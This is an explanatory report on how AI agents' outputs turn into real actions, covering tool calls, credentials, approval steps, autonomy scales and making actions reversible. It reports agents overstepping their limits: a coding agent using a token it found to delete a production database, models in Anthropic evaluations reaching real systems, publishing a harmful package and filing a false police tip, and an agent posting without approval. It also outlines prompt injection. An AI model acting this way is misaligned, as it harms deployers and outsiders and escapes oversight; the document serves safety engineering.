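# How AI Output Becomes Action: Tool Access, Confirmation Thresholds and Binding Outputs

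## How a model's text comes to have effects

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot move money or delete a file on its own. An AI system can issue a refund or wipe a database only if software runs the model's output as an instruction, a person follows its advice, or a rule makes the output binding. People choose and configure these connections, so a sentence that is harmless in one configuration can lose someone money in another, even when it comes from the same model.

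Much of the engineering concerns tool calls, which are structured text in which a model names a function and its arguments for other software to run. That software is called the harness. Modular's *Agent harnesses* describes it as the system that tracks the conversation, gives the model its tools, executes approved actions, returns the results and determines whether to prompt the model again. An agent is a model that makes tool calls in a loop inside a harness until it finishes a task. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the word similarly, for systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and run external tools. The deployer is the organisation that puts such a system to use and configures what it may do.

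### A refund of $80, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer customers and Stripe, a payments company, to handle card payments. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4471 arrived broken and asks for the $80 back.

The shop's developers have already described some tools to the model. Each description has a name, a sentence or two on what the tool is for, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it takes. (Refunding a lost order is one of the examples in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers.) The harness sends these descriptions along with the customer's message, and the model produces something like this:

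```
{"name": "create_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount_cents": 8000}}
```

No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives only the schema and, later, the result, not the code that would issue the refund.

The harness now parses the text, looks up the function and reads the arguments. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments fit the schema, so a refund call will include an order number and an amount. Those values can still be wrong, since a request to refund order 4417 parses even if the customer meant a different order. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application can supply. If the application already has the number of the order the customer is viewing, the tool should be `submit_refund()`, with no arguments, and ordinary code should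 fill in the order number.

The harness then applies the shop's own rules. It might check that the amount does not exceed the order total, or that nobody has already refunded the order. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends placing such checks next to the tool that has the side effect. OpenAI's checks on user input run only for the first agent in a chain, so they can miss a call that a later agent makes.

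If the call passes, the harness attaches a credential (a key, token or login) that makes an outside system accept the request. Without it, the system would treat the model's text no differently from the same text typed by a stranger. The credential need not appear in anything the model reads or writes. For example, Stripe has a guide to using its services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services. The guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, shows developers how to keep the key in a variable on their own machine. Software then copies the key into the header of each request.

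Every credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources it permits. An ordinary Stripe secret key permits every operation in the account, including refunds and payouts. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that a restricted key has a separate setting of none, read or write for each kind of resource, and that the default is none. If the shop's key lacks write permission for refunds, Stripe returns an error even if the model had a good reason to issue one.

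Otherwise Stripe tries to refund the card. It returns a record of the refund, or an error if the refund fails, as Stripe's *Create a refund* specifies. The harness passes this to the model as more text, and the model either makes another tool call or writes the customer a reply.

Deployers have less control over tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search and code execution. Anthropic notes that these tools have usually finished running by the time the developer's application receives the response. The deployer can switch such a tool on or off, but the deployer's code usually cannot apply a rule between the request and the execution.

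### Draft, queue or run at once

The shop can stop the refund at several points along this path without touching the model.

The harness can treat the model's text as a draft. It writes the proposed refund into the support ticket, and a member of staff who agrees opens Stripe and issues the refund by hand. An engineering course page from VIPS recommends this pattern for refunds and claims, without figures, that most teams require human approval for them.

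The shop can instead queue the call until a person approves it, a pause called a confirmation step. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, a developer adds one setting, `needsApproval: true`, to the tool's definition. When the model calls that tool, the harness records an interruption instead of executing the call and returns a saved state of the run. Someone approves or rejects the call, perhaps the next day, and the run resumes from where it stopped. The setting can also be a function that returns yes or no for each call, according to OpenAI's *人机协作*, the Chinese edition of its guide to human review. A shop could therefore let refunds under $50 through and hold the $80 one. The $50 limit would be a confirmation threshold, the level of risk, value or uncertainty above which an action needs approval.

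Or the shop can leave the setting out, and the refund goes through as soon as the call passes the rules.

The model's output is exactly the same in all three cases. It is an operative act only when the harness runs it at once. An operative act is an output that changes something in the world, or someone's legal position, without a further decision by anyone. When the output is a draft or goes into a queue, the person who issues or approves the refund makes the operative decision.

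A few lines of configuration can determine whether an agent's action waits for a person's approval or runs immediately. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement*, a worked example on its developer site, describes a refund agent built with the open-source framework Portia. The agent reads a customer's email about a dead hoverboard, compares it with a refund policy in a text file and judges whether the policy allows a refund. It then looks up the customer and the payment. Just before the call that creates the refund, an instruction in the harness, only a few lines long, halts the run and shows a person the request and the model's reasoning. If the person types "y", the refund goes out; otherwise the program exits without creating it. Without that instruction, the agent would issue the refund without asking anyone.

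The service that receives an agent's request can also pause it for approval. Stripe, for example, can require human confirmation before creating a refund when an agent acts with a user's own login. The user follows a link to Stripe's web dashboard and approves the refund there. Stripe then gives the agent an approval token, and the user tells the agent to try again. A request expires if nobody approves it within 24 hours. This requirement is separate from any approval setting in the harness, so a shop's refunds may still wait for approval at Stripe even if the shop has configured its agent to issue them at once. An auditor who reads only the harness's settings could wrongly conclude either that a refund will wait for human approval or that it won't.

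### Three routes to an effect

In the cases described so far, software executes the model's output. This route is the easiest to trace because each step leaves a log, and it is the one that permissions and confirmation steps govern.

Output also takes effect when a person acts on it. In 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Information, which first reported the incident, wrote of an agent "taking action without approval". A Meta spokesperson, quoted in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*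 (2026), said that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee could have avoided the incident by running other checks.

Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different events. A model can post to a forum only through software, so the post was an operative act, though a small one. The data was exposed because a person read the post and chose to follow it. A footer had labelled the reply as automated, and the spokesperson said the employee knew it came from a bot. Restricting the agent's credentials would not have prevented the exposure, because a person who carries out a model's advice uses their own access.

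An output can also be binding, meaning that a law, a contract or an institution's own rule treats it as settling a matter, whether or not software executes anything. If a lender declines every applicant below a certain credit score, the score settles the application whether a program or a clerk sends the letter. A chatbot's promise to a customer may commit the company that runs it. Binding outputs can bypass a confirmation step. The shop might queue every refund for approval and still let the model tell the customer in the chat that the $80 is on its way.

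### Reversibility and error tolerance

The consequences of a wrong output depend on the reversibility of the action it leads to, meaning how far someone can restore the earlier state of affairs and how much effort or money that takes. Refunds mostly can't be reversed. Shop staff have "a very short window" in which to cancel a card refund, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, and they must do it by hand in the dashboard. Software can cancel a refund only while it is waiting for the customer to do something, a status that only some payment methods can enter, according to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*. An agent that can issue a card refund with one call will therefore generally have no call to cancel it. Once the window has closed, the shop has to charge the customer again, which may mean sending a payment link and relying on the customer to pay.

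Error tolerance is the number and size of mistakes a deployer can absorb in a given task. Suppose the shop issues 500 refunds a day, averaging $80, and gets 1% of them wrong. It loses at most $400 a day on those five refunds, which may well be less than the wages of the people who would otherwise check all 500. The same error rate would be intolerable if each mistake erased a customer's records. So it can be reasonable to run a hard-to-reverse action immediately, provided that each error is small and errors don't accumulate unnoticed.

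### Five levels of autonomy

The choice between drafting, queuing and running concerns one action, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale for the agent as a whole. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each level is named after the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent.

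To show that the levels do not depend on the model, they use the same model, tools, computer, and request at every level. The model can operate a computer's graphical interface, and the request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request | Where the level suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
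| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries, summaries and code | High-stakes expert work in which an agent's errors are costly |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit a shared plan and divide the work; the user can take over at any time | Tasks the agent can't reliably finish, or that the user wants to learn |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works; the user comments, pauses it and requests changes, but may have no way to take over | Long tasks that depend on the user's expertise or preferences |
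| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for logins, dead ends and actions that need a sign-off | Many small decisions with low stakes |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs or switch it off | Closed test environments, or material too complex for a user to improve on |

On this scale, a shop that queues all refunds for approval runs a level 4 agent, and so does a shop that queues only refunds above $5,000. This suggests that level 4 is broad enough to include much of what a builder has to decide, such as which actions wait for approval and who approves them. The difference between levels 4 and 5 can also be small. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can earn money only after its user clicks to approve. They argue that if the user simply clicks, the risk is similar to that of an agent that needs no click.

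Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. A very capable model has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency depends on the tools an agent has. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The shop controls the two separately. The scope of the Stripe key limits what the agent can do, and the approval setting determines how much of that it does without approval.

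The refund example supports the claim as to mechanism, since one setting changes the agent's autonomy without changing the model. Whether developers set autonomy deliberately in practice is an empirical question, and the framework is conceptual, not based on experiments. The framework is also somewhat inconsistent. To measure an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose running it on a set of tasks without user help, then adding help in stages until it passes a chosen success rate. The least user involvement it needs to pass determines its level. A better model needs less help, so putting one into the same harness with the same approval settings could raise the agent's level under this test, even though nobody had redesigned anything.

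## Deciding what the output can reach: tools, credentials and networks

The shop's refund agent had one tool and one Stripe key, so it was easy to list what it could do. This is harder for coding agents, because most have a tool that runs any command on a computer. Through that tool, they can open any file there and contact anything the network allows. Someone has to list what an agent's output can trigger before anyone can decide which of its actions should wait for approval.

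### What belongs on the list

The list of what an AI's output can reach starts with its tools, because the developer has already written them down. A tool with a narrow function adds one item, but a tool that runs code adds everything that the account it runs under is allowed to do.

The credentials that the harness attaches to calls also determine what the output can reach. Each key allows whatever the receiving service will accept with it, which may be much more than the job the key was made for. The agent may also be able to find credentials that nobody gave it, in configuration files, old scripts or the settings of other programs on the same machine. If it can run code, it can use those too.

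Network access needs its own entry because many outside systems accept requests without a credential, so a review of an agent's credentials would not show that it can reach them. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic was testing, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide through a public web form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the form's name and contact fields were optional and that the model left them blank.

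Shared disks, databases and software registries also belong on the list because other systems depend on them. If a test system and a live system use the same disk, an agent confined to the test system can still damage the live one.

Some capabilities are dangerous only in combination. The programmer Simon Willison calls access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains that models follow instructions in the material they read, and can't reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or a calendar event (a technique called prompt injection). An agent with all three capabilities can therefore end up sending private data to the attacker. A tool that searches email may be harmless in one session and risky in the next, depending on the other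 tools in use, and users routinely combine tools from several suppliers.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud platform that hosts applications and databases. The agent was part of Cursor, a tool for writing software, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

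The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a disk attached to a Railway service. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

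The volume's backups were on the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe records, calendars and confirmation emails while people were arriving to collect cars.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model produced it afterwards, on request.

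Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the interface deleted the volume at once, with no way to undo it. He disputes Crane's claim that nobody could restrict a Railway token and that every token in effect gave full control. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and a customer can narrow a project token to a single environment. Users can also grant specific permissions to an outside application through OAuth, a login method. PocketOS had an account token, the widest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path led to too much access.

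That answers only part of the complaint, because Crane wanted to limit tokens by operation as well as by location. Abdelwahab describes workspace and project tokens by where they apply, and mentions granular permissions only for OAuth. A project token created to manage production domains might therefore still have been able to delete a production volume.

They also differ on the backups. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway recovered the database, and he reports that the customer was running again with all its data. Crane posted before the recovery, and Techzine, drawing on Crane's account, reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from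 the past few months. Readers who saw only the early coverage may still believe this.

A single change at any of these layers would have prevented the loss or kept it small:

| Layer | What was in place | One change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine | A production token in a file the agent could open | Do staging work where there are no production credentials |
| The harness | The request ran without approval | Hold requests to outside services until a person approves |
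| The token | Access to the whole account | Issue a token that permits only domain changes |
| Railway's interface | Immediate deletion on one request | Delay the deletion, or require approval through a channel the agent can't use |
| The backups | Copies on the volume itself | Keep a recent copy that the same token can't delete |

Changing the backups would not have stopped the deletion, but PocketOS would have lost only the data added since the last copy. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, which is why the wording about the channel matters. If Railway had only required an extra field containing the word "DELETE", an agent could have filled it in as easily as the rest of the request.

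Railway chose to delay permanent deletion, announcing in its changelog of 1 May that volume deletions made through the API can now be undone for 48 hours (Railway, 2026). Previously, people deleting volumes through the dashboard had this protection, but software using the API did not.

Railway also recommends that agents connect through its own Model Context Protocol server. The user logs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may touch, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. Abdelwahab overstates the protection in adding that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway's interface with a key it had found, and even a well-designed set of tools does not block that route while an agent can get hold of such a key.

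### Least privilege and its upkeep

Security engineers call the general remedy least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Permission frameworks for agents, granular enough for an organisation to govern by policy, came third in importance. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

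A scope can limit a credential to one environment or a short period, as well as to particular operations and resources. The shop's refund key would have write permission for refunds and little else. Someone has to work out which permissions the task needs, and do it again whenever the task changes. If the shop runs ten agents that each use three services, separate credentials mean 30 keys to store, replace and revoke. Missing permissions are also easier to notice than excess ones, because the agent gets an error the first time it needs something the key doesn't allow, and somebody fixes it that day. Excess permissions cause no error, so they can go unnoticed until something like the PocketOS deletion.

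Separating test from production requires a second set of servers, databases and keys, plus realistic but fake test data. The test copy also has to be updated as production changes, and it protects outsiders only while the AI can't reach the production system. Search Engine Journal reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it.

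A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. It can isolate files, the network or both. Isolating one does not isolate the other, though people sometimes assume it does. A Docker container, a common way to package software with its own file system, normally keeps an agent from altering the machine it runs on but still lets it reach the internet. In the PocketOS case, isolating the files would have kept the agent from seeing the token, and blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the request. But an agent without a network can't look up documentation online or download software. Someone has to approve each exception to the block and later notice when it is no longer needed.

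Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of how much work this can take at a large company. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, cutting the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and tightening its sandboxes. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. A small shop would have far less to do, since much of the work was meant to protect model weights and customer data from well-resourced attackers.

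### Tool annotations

A harness that connects to someone else's tools needs information about what they do. The Model Context Protocol lets a server's developer attach four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, to each tool. If the developer leaves one out, it defaults to the more cautious value.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Suggested value for a refund tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
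| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | It may destroy or overwrite things, where a false value means it only adds | True | Arguably false |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | False, unless something blocks duplicates |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or content | True | True |

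According to the Model Context Protocol's reference documentation, the destructive and idempotent labels matter only if a tool is not read-only. These labels don't show whether an action can be reversed. In the refund example, the tool adds a record and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly mark it as non-destructive even though the shop has almost no way to reverse a refund.

Harnesses mostly use the annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. A read-only tool from a trusted server might run immediately, while a destructive one brings up a dialog. An organisation could also write rules based on the annotations, such as blocking open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data.

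All four annotations are hints. A server's developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so the specification requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a label that was known to be untrustworthy. The protocol leaves each harness's developers to decide how much weight to give the hints. Spahr-Summers's doubt seems right for servers written by strangers, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the label is true. It is less of a concern when the same company writes both the server and the harness.

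The Model Context Protocol's maintainers say that many servers have no annotations, some harnesses do not apply the cautious defaults strictly, and no harness shows the annotations in its approval prompts. They advise relying on network controls and sandboxes for guarantees. Perfect annotations would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent did not go through an annotated tool.

### Instructions and enforced limits

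An instruction in a prompt has a similar weakness. It affects what the model is likely to produce, but it never reaches the receiving system. A limit in the receiving system, such as the permissions on the shop's Stripe key, applies to the request itself, whatever text led to it.

The PocketOS agent's instructions included safety rules. One, which the agent quoted afterwards, prohibited destructive commands in git (a program for tracking versions of code) unless the user asked for them. The rule doesn't literally cover cloud disks. The agent later wrote as if it did, but nobody can count on a model to extend a rule that way before it acts. Crane concludes that prompts are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the token system and the interface that receives the request.

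A model can violate even an instruction that fits the case exactly. Search Engine Journal reports that in another Anthropic evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, expecting one more confirmation page.

Small failure rates add up. Suppose an agent obeys a rule 999 times out of 1,000 and meets 20 situations a day in which breaking it would help finish the task. Over a year, it would meet 7,300 such situations and break the rule about seven times. A company running ten such agents would have about 73 breaches a year. An enforced limit has no comparable failure rate if it is set up correctly and covers every route.

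Prompts are still worth writing carefully. When Anthropic re-ran parts of one incident with added clues that Claude Opus 4.7 wasn't authorised to do what it was doing, the model went ahead much less often.

### Anthropic's tests on live systems

That incident was one of four in which somebody set up the limit incorrectly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three on 30 July, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer in a made-up scenario. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, noticed. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding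 between the two companies. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of one company's production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. By the time of the July disclosure, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations it covered, and neither had noticed anything.

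Finding the affected runs depended on knowing which ones had internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs in which a model could have had access, but that set was incomplete and left out the fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It argued that models told they were in a simulation could reasonably treat what they found as simulated. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but when researchers re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes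 the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing and their conduct as reckless.

The later account is more convincing because it rests on experiments, while the earlier one relied heavily on what the models had written about themselves. The internet connection is still just as important, because Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been kept offline as intended, and closing a network is much easier than retraining a model.

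By 31 August Anthropic had changed how it and its partners run such tests. Cybersecurity evaluations now run by default in a sandbox that connects only to the model, and the keys are kept outside the sandbox. Before every evaluation, testers must verify this configuration and check that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. Prompts must list what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment that may be false. Anthropic also added an automatic classifier that can block an action before it runs.

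These measures did not cover every test. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further actions on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Models had submitted forms they should not have, run commands on an outside server and obtained data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier four and their real-world impact minimal. But the Philadelphia police, who received the false tip in July, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic had discovered the submission on 28 September.

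The cause here was partly different, because public benchmarks for web search run on the live internet by default, so a model could reach real recipients without any misconfiguration. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and restricted what Claude can do with its web tools. Search Engine Journal reports that the new measures blocked every one of the disclosed cases when Anthropic tested them. That is a useful minimum, but it doesn't show how well the measures would work on new kinds of cases. In response to the incidents, US officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on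 government sites and fake police tip*.

### Scoring autonomy from the code

The autonomy test that Feng and colleagues propose involves running the agent, and Anthropic's experience shows that test runs can do damage. An auditor can learn a good deal without running the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for scoring an agent from its orchestration code, the part of the harness that routes text between models, tools and people. The auditor searches the code for certain settings and rates five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. The method was developed on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents.

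| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Code execution switched off | Code execution off, but the agent can call prepared functions | Nothing switches code execution off |
| Environment | Docker container, no browser configured | Docker container with a browser | No container |
| Orchestration | At most one round or automatic reply | A set limit above one | No limit |
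| Human involvement | `human_input_mode` set to ALWAYS | TERMINATE, or a mixture | NEVER |
| Observability | The user sees a display of what the agent does | Logs or similar records | No records |

Three researchers scored ten applications this way. Eight rated higher on actions, seven on environment and seven on human involvement, and all ten kept some kind of record. The sample was small, and Cihon and colleagues picked half of the applications as uniquely significant, so these counts do not describe agents in general.

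Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 overall, which the paper calls substantial. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The score was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, so the method is least reliable for judging what an agent can reach. Developers often add their own tools or a second framework, and AutoGen's settings don't show what those can do.

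Some settings also provide less human oversight than their names suggest. An agent set to ALWAYS seeks human input after every step, but if the developer has supplied an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay. In two of the applications, one agent consulted a person, but the agents doing the work never did. An auditor who finds that a person is involved still has to check which agents that person can stop.

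An inspection of this kind would probably have flagged an agent like the one at PocketOS, since it ran commands on an ordinary machine without asking. The inspection would have missed the token, which was in an unrelated file, and the token's scope, which depended on Railway's settings. To find both, an auditor has to search the machine for keys and check with the issuing service what each key permits.

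## Sorting actions by consequence and making them reversible

An agent can usually reach too many tools for anyone to write a rule for each one. It is easier to sort the tools by their consequences and set one rule for each group, such as tools that delete data, make payments or send messages.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorts actions along three dimensions. The first is the type of action: reading, creating, changing, deleting, sending, spending, running code, controlling something physical, or handling credentials. A tool can have more than one type. The second is the sensitivity of the data, such as health, financial or location records. The third, externality, is whether the action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. The first two need to be separate because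 a rule based on action type alone would let an agent read a bank statement, since the action is only a read.

None of this shows whether anyone can undo the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for that:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Run |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Run, then notify |
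| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or run within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Never run without explicit authorisation |

An action is R1 only if it meets three conditions. The earlier state must have been recorded in full. Whoever acts must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may satisfy only the first condition.

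By these criteria, an $80 refund issued in error is R3, because getting the money back usually depends on the customer. Charging a customer $80 in error is closer to R2, since the shop can refund it. The classes measure recoverability rather than harm, so a compensable action can still do serious damage before anyone compensates for it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is prohibitively expensive, so an action that a large company can reverse may be irreversible for a small one.

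### By whom and until when

In October 2025, Replit, a platform for building software, began keeping deleted databases for seven days (Replit, 2025). An agent on the platform could delete a database by itself, but at first only Replit's support staff could restore it.

Whether a deletion can be reversed can depend as much on how it is made as on who makes it. Railway's 48-hour recovery window covered deletions made through the dashboard but not those made through the API. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a database volume through the API and asked on the company's forum whether any copy survived. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

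A reversible action becomes irreversible when its recovery window expires. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. Deployers should base the retention period on how long their staff might take to notice a mistake.

### One command, several classes

The command `git push` uploads code changes to a shared repository. Colleagues can usually revert a bad change to a private repository, but if the repository is public and the change contains a password, strangers may have copied the password before anyone reverts it. Likewise, deleting a file is R1 if the agent can restore a complete copy from elsewhere, but may be R4 if no copy exists.

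Commands sometimes affect something other than their intended target. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats an unescaped tilde as shorthand for that directory. Another agent deleted 48,000 files by mishandling Windows junctions, which are links from one folder to another (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*).

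The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live system to a similar mix-up in February 2026 while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Fortune (2026) reported that a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real, and it erased the production system instead of some duplicates that could have been deleted harmlessly.

An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. Fetching a web page is normally a read, but an agent that has just read private data can leak it in the request. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that reclassifies as R4 any call that could send data out once the agent has read data in that session, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs through it, including 29 in which they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. The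 guard would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have paused 18. All 11 additional pauses depended on treating web retrieval as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard produced only nine more approval requests than the simpler rule's 1,895.

Their classifier also looks at the arguments of a call, and puts any call it doesn't recognise in R4. A rule may lower the class only for a narrowly defined form of a call. For example, a rule may not lower the class of every database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading, because such a command can call functions that change things.

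Whether an action can be undone can depend on more than the arguments in the tool call. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text from a rich text editor. Anyone who wants to class "close tab" as restorable has to know which browser and editor the agent will be using.

### Techniques for making actions reversible

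Soft deletion hides an item and erases it later. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a typical version for its computer-vision platform. Deleted projects stay in a trash folder for 30 days, and administrators can limit who may delete or restore them. Users can also empty the trash immediately, so soft deletion gives little protection against an agent with permission to do that.

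Messages and payments can't be restored from a trash folder, but the system can delay sending them. The shop could hold each refund request for an hour before sending it to Stripe, so a refund cancelled in that time would never have to be undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) extends this to groups of actions that belong together. Its software holds irreversible actions, and any others it can delay, until the whole group is ready. It lets reversible outside actions run and compensates for them where possible if the group fails. *Cordon* (2026) similarly stages a task's external effects and checks them together before releasing any. Staging is awkward when the agent needs a reply, such as a booking reference, before it can take the next step. It also requires actions to be classified correctly, because a mislabelled payment would go out at once.

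Restoring a snapshot returns a system to an earlier state, but it can also destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files that a person had edited after an agent did. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the person's edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot with both sets of changes, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have missed the loss.

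Version control systems such as Git can revert individual changes. But as Zhong and colleagues point out, Git misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the large or sensitive ones. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

A compensating action makes up for an effect without erasing it, as a refund does for a mistaken charge. Database researchers formalised this approach in the 1980s as the saga, in which each step has a compensating step. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Some of the original effect usually remains. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a mistaken message, which can be followed by a cancellation notice, but only after people have read it. The system it describes shows the user a preview of a rollback and marks the effects it can't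 compensate for, so that the user doesn't mistake a partial rollback for a complete one.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises systems that let a model choose the compensation, because the model can make one up. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation. This is sensible for the shop, because an agent allowed to correct its mistakes with refunds can also issue refunds in error. *Agent libOS* also blocks automatic retries when the outcome of a call is unknown. If the connection drops just after a refund request, a retry could pay the customer twice.

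No technique can recall information once someone has read it. Replacing a leaked key stops its further use but does not retrieve data that someone has already copied with it. Other people may also have acted before a change is reversed. PocketOS got its data back, but by then customers had turned up for cars whose bookings were missing.

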